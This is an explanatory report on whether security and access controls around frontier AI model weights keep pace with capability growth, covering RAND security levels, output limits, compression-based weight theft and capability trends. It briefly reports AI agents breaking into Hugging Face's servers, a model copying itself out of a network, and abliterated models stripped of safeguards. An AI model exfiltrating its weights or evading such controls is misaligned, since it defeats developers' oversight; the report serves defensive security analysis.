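# Do access controls on frontier AI model weights keep pace with capability growth?

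## What it means for controls on model weights to keep pace

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies those by its weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, or scores its answers to problems, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, a description of the model's structure and enough computing power can run the model without asking the company that trained it.

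Companies and governments restrict access to the weights of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. An access control is any technical or organisational limit on who can read, copy or use weights. Whether these controls have kept pace with the models' capabilities depends on the measure, because a developer can introduce a restriction on its own schedule that still protects very little.

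### What a copy is worth

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and some test scores close to those of the best closed models of that summer. On ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software projects from scratch, K3 scored 77.8 against 76.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it trailed Fable 5 by 43.5 to 53.3. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), so it fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Running it takes a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, which a mid-sized company could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. Most users would rent access instead. Seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter were already selling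 it, Willison (2026) wrote, most of them at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

Making such a file costs far more. Leading models take hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), gives figures for an earlier generation. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while processing a thousand tokens cost less than half a cent. At that rate, the price of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. The cost of the most expensive training run has since risen roughly tenfold, according to the chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

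Those sums leave out most of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs also accounted for a minority of this spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Someone who copies a model's weights benefits from all of that research without having paid for it.

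Someone who obtains a model's weights gets a finished model but only part of the know-how for building the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that weights do reveal some of the methods behind them. Know-how is also much harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights are bulky, a company can keep them on a limited set of servers, and most staff can work with them through interfaces that don't give access to the file. The relative ease of securing weights is a good part of why RAND chose to focus on them.

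### Guarding, licensing and permission

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Customers send it text and get text back through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has released for download. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) take the term to also imply a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, code and data are released without conditions. The levels in between include interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it a little further on their own examples. Most models called "open source" fall short of the top level because their developers hold back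 the training code and data.

Some restrictions on weights protect the file from thieves and untrustworthy insiders. Others set terms, through the choice of access level and the licence that comes with a download. Under K3's licence, companies that offer the model as a service and take in more than $20 million over any twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. The licence for its predecessor, K2, asked the largest commercial users only to display the model's name. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a finer set of terms, with tiers of release that depend on concrete safety tests and no release for a model that fails them.

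The remaining kind of control is government permission. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that access began to return on 1 July, after the company agreed to a set of security commitments and the department dropped its licence requirement.

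These restrictions constrain different people. Security measures can stop a thief but not a developer that decides to publish the weights, and RAND points out that securing any particular copy has no value after publication. A licence binds a company with revenue and lawyers but has little effect on a criminal group. A government order binds developers within that government's jurisdiction. The US government could take Fable 5 offline in an evening but has no comparable way to withdraw K3.

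### Why a release is final

Anthropic could comply so quickly because its customers had access to the model but no copies of it. Once users have downloaded published weights, they can copy, modify, host and redistribute them without the developer being able to see or influence what they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes the steps before release for this reason. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this deters many casual users. However, a determined user will find a copy that someone else saved. The developer also cannot be sure that anyone will install a corrected version. Michaelov and colleagues see this permanence as an advantage because scientists can rerun an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas a company may alter or retire a hosted model at any time.

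A model's safeguards do not reliably hold once its weights have been downloaded. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so tamper-resistant training can at most make removing them laborious. Often someone has already done this work. A Hugging Face search for "abliterated", a term for models stripped of their refusals, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

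Theft has the same result, and is in some respects worse, because closed models are on average more capable than open ones and a thief lacks the reputation and legal exposure that make companies careful. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because copying leaves the original in place and the victim may never notice.

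Restricting too little or too late is therefore harder to correct than restricting too much. A government or company can loosen an excessive restriction a few weeks later, as the Commerce Department did, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that got out before it tightened controls.

### Gap, lag and holding time

Three quantities help to pin down "keeping pace".

The protection gap on date t is R(t) − P(t), where R(t) is the level of protection called for on that date and P(t) is the level in place. Both are usually given as RAND security levels, a five-step scale based on the strength of the attacker a system can stop. The levels are ranks, so a gap of two is worse than a gap of one, but not necessarily twice as bad.

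The lag is the time from the date a protection was due to the date it was in place, and it is negative if the protection was early. Bengio and colleagues estimate that some upgrades, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would likely take years. A developer that starts work only when the need is obvious can therefore expect a long lag.

The holding time runs from the day a restriction on some capability begins until people can get comparable capability despite the restriction. A rival may publish equally good weights, a thief may leak the restricted ones, or another developer may narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the restricted model's outputs.

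These meanings of "keeping pace" can conflict. For example, a hypothetical developer has promised to protect any model's weights at level 3 within six months of that model crossing a stated danger threshold. In this example, capable states want the weights, and stopping them would take level 4.

| Date | Event | Level in place | Gap by the promise | Gap against state attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
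| 1 March 2027 | A new model crosses the threshold | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 15 August 2027 | The developer completes its upgrade | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 September 2027 | The upgrade falls due | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 December 2027 | A rival publishes weights with comparable ability | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The lag is minus 17 days, so the developer was not late. But the holding time is nine months, and the developer had its promised protection in place for only the last three and a half. A spy who copied the file in June would have faced level 2 defences, even though the developer had broken no promise, and would still have the file in September.

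Lag and holding time can also diverge in the opposite direction. A second developer might finish its upgrade four months late, suffer no theft in the interval, and find that nobody matches its model for two years. Its holding time would be excellent despite its poor lag. That result depends partly on luck, which is a reason to keep measuring lag even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Promises, attackers and harm

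The level "called for" in these definitions has to come from somewhere, and the choice decides much of the answer.

The easiest test is whether a developer has kept its own promises, particularly if-then commitments, in which it promises to put a stated protection in place if a model reaches a stated threshold. An outsider can check whether the developer did so on time. But the developer chose both the level of protection and the deadline, so meeting every commitment may only mean that the commitments were undemanding.

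Judging controls by likely attackers avoids that problem but requires deciding who the attackers are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what it would take to protect a given asset from an adversary of a given strength, and leave the choice of adversary to the organisation. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's level 3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that, at this rating, the companies can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remain open to espionage by technically advanced states. The same rating could therefore be adequate against criminals but not against an intelligence service. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, though Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more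 investment.

The last yardstick is the harm a copy could do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) estimates this from where people deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. By this standard, some models need no restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worries about models that could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus, when building the defence would take years. By that reasoning, the nine months in the invented example could be ample time for software companies to patch their flaws but far too little for vaccine makers.

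The harm from a release also depends on what is already available. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as the danger that a release adds beyond existing models and other technologies. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored at a comparable level. Releasing gpt-oss-120b therefore added little to what open models could already do on that test. But every developer can make the same argument about its own small advance, and together these advances can add up to a large increase in risk.

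Some in the industry would dispute the premise that tighter controls are safer. An open letter of 24 July 2026, signed by 235 companies according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), argues that closed models can fail or be breached in ways that outsiders cannot detect. CBS News reported that when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, so it used open-weight models for the investigation. Amodei replied to the letter that broad access seems at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and that testing before release should settle the question. If the signatories are right about some capability, a restriction on it could meet every deadline and still leave defenders worse off, and this failure would show up only in a measure of harm.

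## Rating how well weights are guarded

RAND built its five security levels by working out who might steal a model, how they could do it, and what would stop them. Each level, such as SL3, therefore stands for both a class of attacker that a system should withstand and a list of measures that RAND's experts thought would achieve this. A company can implement most of the measures and still fail to withstand the attacker.

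### From attackers to levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were former employees of such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the wider security industry and two experts on insider threats.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each able to do everything the classes below it can. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a leading intelligence service might run more than a hundred operations a year at OC4 and reserve OC5 for its few most important targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published research, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

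RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. Fifteen exploit conventional weaknesses in computer security, such as outdated software, stolen passwords and forgotten copies. Another fifteen go through buildings, suppliers or people, and include break-ins, tampered equipment and bribery. Five are specific to AI, and the last three involve eavesdropping on a system or reaching a network with no outside connection. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public.

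The experts gave 190 scores, rating how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs further steps to reach them. RAND showed the experts its provisional scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. It rejected any claim that a class could not carry out an attack if that class was known to have done so.

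RAND placed each measure against an attack at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 for that attack. For example, if an attack scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, then 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, measures against it start at SL4, because nobody below OC4 is likely to succeed. Eight of the 38 vectors follow this pattern, so a company can ignore them unless it is worried about states as well as criminals and its own staff. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts, mainly to add overlapping defences in case one fails.

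Each score describes one operation, so it understates the risk to a company that many groups are attacking. If 20 groups each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%.

### What each level adds

Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Second-factor logins, regular updates, a log of who opened the weights |
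| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, narrow interfaces, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, strict limits on who may supply software and hardware |

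RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but it is more cautious about SL5, the highest level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

SL2 is mostly good ordinary security practice, applied without gaps. Companies may not keep weights on laptops, and RAND wants them to start gathering copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because they cannot control access to copies they have lost track of. Researchers may make copies within the internal network as long as each copy meets the same rules. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at this level.

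At SL3, staff can no longer copy the full weights on their own. Copying requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people have the ability to do it. Everyone else works with the weights through an interface. The most restrictive kind only accepts and returns text. Researchers who need more freedom can run any code in an environment that limits total output, or work on an isolated network in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. These rules make debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) harder, because much of the popular software for both needs full access to the weights.

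The insider programme at SL3 includes background checks for all employees, fresh screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and a way to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed something wrong before the arrest. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

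From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software at the most critical points. A program that limits output can contain a flaw, so hardware enforces the limit instead, for example a cable that cannot carry data any faster than the limit allows. The limit also covers every connection to the outside, whereas at SL3 it covers only certain interfaces. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The security team grows from about two dozen people (or 5% of all staff, if that is more) to about 100, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of state-level attackers.

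RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, another SL4 measure, is valuable. Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them. In 2024 it was not yet ready for production use on AI chips.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet. Some of the equipment did not exist, and a company would probably need help from its government.

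### From a scale to a list of controls

RAND said in 2024 that its security levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The levels described measures in a sentence or two and left the details to each security team. An outside assessor would have had to decide what counted as, say, a narrow interface before checking whether a company had one.

Companies could not adopt an existing security standard unchanged. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used standards with the way frontier developers train models, and concluded that the standards were not designed for this purpose. Conventional security inspects data as it enters or leaves a building. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between the chips, at volumes that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to handle, and the internal network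 has no points where a guard program could inspect or block it. Training runs also save checkpoints, snapshots that let the run resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and existing standards don't adequately cover who may access it. The foundation recommended overlays, in which a company keeps a proven standard and writes down what has to change for AI.

The newer documents build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that auditors and government contractors already know. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) adapts 262 controls from the catalogue to cover 31 attack vectors that its researchers rate as highly feasible. The controls are meant to defend against organised crime and insiders, the same attackers as in the original SL3, and companies can adopt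 them in stages.

The SL5 Task Force, a project of a US non-profit, has started writing a standard for the top level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI developers, chip makers, data-centre operators and government representatives among the participants. The June 2026 version of the standard has 43 controls. This count isn't comparable with RAND's 262 for SL3, because the task force wrote down only what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, and took most of the controls in existing high-security standards as given.

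Thiergart and colleagues describe developing and using models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building, which hold the weights, the systems that need direct access to them and as little other software as possible. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and data too large to send at that speed travels on encrypted physical media. Their main use case is a company whose best models do AI research in-house, so they can accept a network that customers can't reach.

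The standard acknowledges that several parts of this design remain uncertain. A developer that now trains one model across several sites might have to stop if large transfers must go by road. Private companies may be unable to vet employees as thoroughly as governments do. Current AI chips also fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the feature that shields memory from the rest of the machine depends on a separate processor, and chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. The standard also classes a model that tries to copy itself out of the network as an insider threat, but this draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

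RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of running a finished model safely. Its design splits the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. For the most critical components, engineers would prove mathematically that the circuit meets its specification. RAND says operators can build such a centre today with proven technology. This is compatible with its 2024 statement that SL5 was out of reach, because that statement concerned internet-connected systems. The new design gives up most connectivity, fixes the software in place and restricts who can enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the design does not offer SL5 protection to a model that millions of people use through an app.

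The US government's contribution is at an earlier stage. In July, NIST released a draft for comment, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), in which Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. They name model theft as a major threat and want operators to work out how much protection the weights need compared with the raw and intermediate data. They also mention that high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways. But the draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to other work. It therefore largely leaves out the fifteen of RAND's 38 vectors that go through buildings, suppliers or people. NIST intends the draft as groundwork for guidelines, and a company could not claim an SL rating by following all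 of its recommendations.

### The arithmetic of an output limit

Output limits appear at SL3, SL4 and SL5, and they are unusual among security measures because anyone can calculate how much protection they give. If a file has size S and data can leave at a rate r, then sending the whole file out takes at least

T = S / r,

regardless of how the thief got in.

A two-terabyte weight file, slightly larger than Kimi K3's, would take about 23 days to copy over a connection that carries one megabyte a second. A thief who could compress the file first would need less time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, made a small open model's weights 16 times smaller with little loss of ability. If that also worked for the two-terabyte file, the thief would have to copy only 125 gigabytes, which would take about a day and a half.

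The difference matters because a longer leak gives the defender more chances to notice it. Suppose the monitoring team has a 5% chance of spotting the leak on any given day. A thief would then escape notice about 31% of the time over 23 days and 93% of the time over a day and a half.

RAND's example of a limit for SL4 is much stricter than a megabyte a second. It allows 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year, which for this file means 100 gigabytes, or about 3 kilobytes a second. At that rate the full file would take 20 years to leave, by which time it would be worthless. The compressed file would take 15 months, when the model could still be valuable. To make the compressed file take 20 years too, the company would have to calculate the 5% from the compressed size, which would lower the limit to about 200 bytes a second.

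Such limits conflict with selling access to a model. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 3 kilobytes a second is roughly 800 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a few dozen conversations at once. A limit of 200 bytes a second would allow one or two. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies serving models to the public often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits for this reason. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would lose companies little business, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

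The limits are much easier to work within for a model that only a company's own researchers use. RAND suggests that approved researchers at SL3 could each have a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A dishonest researcher who used the whole allowance to copy the compressed file would need more than ten years, while an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two and a half months. The number of accounts therefore matters as much as the size of the allowance, and RAND's example allows much more copying in total than the 1% a year it suggests for the same kind of access.

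Researchers have proposed ways to ease the conflict for public models. Rinberg and colleagues check whether a model would really have produced the responses it sends, which leaves little room to hide stolen data in them. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses the fact that text compresses far better than weights, which lets a company tighten the limit without cutting off its customers. In the most extreme version, the strongest model only answers brief questions from a weaker model, which writes the text that customers see.

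All of these limits depend on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that companies will need other controls if it fails. It could fail if developers learn to fit dangerous abilities into much smaller models, since a small file can be sent out without exceeding a limit chosen for a large one.

### How a rating goes wrong

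The levels are based on informed opinion, since nobody has tested the 190 combinations of attack and attacker. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion, not a true average. A rough centre is a reasonable summary where the experts agreed, as they did about the weaker attackers and about what belongs in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed widely about the strongest attackers. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A midpoint between those views may match no expert's opinion, so the difference between SL2 and SL3 is better supported than the difference between SL4 and SL5.

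If the scores are wrong, they are more likely to be too low than too high. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The make-up of the panel may also have lowered the scores, because 18 of the 32 experts worked or had worked at the kind of company being rated. They know the systems best, but they also know how much each measure would burden their colleagues. The measures that experts disputed most at SL4 and SL5 were the ones that would hurt productivity and collaboration.

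A second kind of error comes from adding up. A thief needs only one route, so strength on one route does nothing for another. If pᵢ is the level of protection against the i-th category of attack, the protection of the whole system is

P = min(p₁, p₂, …, p₉).

A company at level 4 in eight of the nine categories and level 2 in the last averages 3.8, but its weights are protected only to level 2. Counting controls is misleading in the same way. A company can have 250 of the 262 controls in the SL3 standard (95%), but a thief can still steal the model from its checkpoints if the missing 12 include the controls that protect them.

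A company's weak point may also lie outside what its rating covers. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public service and installation at a customer's site. A company could truthfully report SL3 for its public service while its researchers work with copies under SL2 rules. SL3 also covers both outside criminals and the company's own employees, and these threats need partly different measures, so a company may be ready for one and exposed to the other. A rating for weights also leaves out the know-how behind them, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate scale with its own 44 attack vectors.

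A company's written controls can also go unenforced. A policy may require two people to approve every change to sensitive code while the software still lets an engineer skip the approval in an emergency. RAND addresses this case by specifying that nobody should be able to bypass the rule. Its levels also include increasingly demanding tests for such gaps, which go beyond reading policies and interviewing managers. SL2 calls for an outside review. At SL3, an elite outside team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login, and tries to break in. At SL4, the company's own testers start from inside the protected area and look for ways to get data out.

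Even a real test goes out of date quickly. Guo and Tomlinson note that auditors traditionally check a system at one moment, but an AI data centre changes constantly as the company updates its models and moves its data. They recommend automatic logging at every point where someone touches the data. Standards also need enforcement, which is why RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce theirs.

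Finally, attackers improve while the list of measures stays the same. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some would change substantially. Under its rule, if criminal groups learn an attack that only states could carry out before, the attack's score for OC3 rises above 1 and the measures against it move from SL4 down to SL3. A company assessed against the old list keeps its SL3 rating, although it can no longer stop the attackers that SL3 refers to. The eight vectors that were beyond criminals in 2024 are the obvious ones to monitor. After the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, nobody can assume that a sophisticated intrusion requires human expertise.

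In 2024, RAND advised companies to set output limits on the assumption that weights can be compressed at least tenfold, and preferably more. By January 2026, Brown and colleagues had compressed a small model 16-fold. If frontier models compress equally well, a company that followed the minimum advice would have lost more than a third of its safety margin, even though its equipment and rating had not changed.

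## Comparing the speed of capability growth with the time security upgrades take

A company has to start upgrading its security well before its models become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. To decide when to start, it needs to forecast when the models will reach that point and estimate how long the upgrade will take. The forecast depends on how fast models are improving, which researchers measure in several ways that produce quite different results.

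### How fast models improve

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number, so researchers can compare models from different years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. According to data from September 2026, the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model.

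Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. The line reaches 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model. That range is equivalent to being about three months behind the line to five months ahead of it. Epoch AI calculated the interval by assuming that progress will continue in a straight line, which is uncertain. Its earlier analysis found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, but several different curves fitted each measure well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

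The index is useful for detecting changes in the pace of capability growth, but it is a poor measure of danger. A score of 170 doesn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a large gain in one skill.

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates models by the length of task they can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

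p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes a task at that horizon several times faster than a person would.

The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, presumably for recent models only.

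METR's time-horizon estimates have become very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little left to test its upper limit. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. It has since warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with that set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new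 tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the older tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers were a small, biased sample. Such errors matter less for planning an upgrade, because a planner needs the growth rate more than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A plausible systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

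In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI to argue that the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a company that relies on METR's trend will strengthen its security earlier than necessary. But his argument is weaker for hacking than for office work. An exploit either works or fails, so hacking resembles the clear-cut tasks on which models improve fastest.

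Tests of specific dangerous abilities are the most relevant to security, but also the narrowest. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on a set of hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time using at most 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An attacker with a larger token budget might therefore complete longer tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety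 researchers find*.

All these trends are based mainly on publicly available models. METR recently spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for three unreleased models stronger than any on the market. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models in research. Anthropic removed much of the evidence for that share from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress has been steady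 apart from a single jump in 2026.

A thief can steal weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before the release date that Epoch AI and METR plot on their charts. A company should therefore forecast when it will have a dangerous model in its own data centre, which is earlier than the public trend suggests.

### The jump in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and made it available only to selected organisations. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as a breakthrough, so outside evidence matters.

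Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index similar to its general index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI suggests that some commentators had seen little difference between the two models because some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because both models were already close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks.

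Nearly all of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited networking tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than previous tools had.

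AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and called it a step up, with significant gains on simulated multi-step attacks. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the model finished one 32-step simulation in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, with no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a frontier developer. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes cyber performance as already improving rapidly, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded even AISI's faster February trend. AISI could not yet tell whether they marked the start of a new trend.

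A company that followed only the general index could have missed the jump in hacking ability. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June alongside the closely related Mythos 5, scored just half a point above Epoch AI's trend line for the general index. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview and Epoch AI included its score when fitting the line. Even so, progress in hacking was seven months ahead of expectations, while the general score was almost on trend.

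### Why a jump in hacking counts twice

A leap in hacking ability raises the level of protection a model needs, because more attackers will want its weights and could do more harm with them. It also lowers the level that existing defences provide, because they now face stronger attackers.

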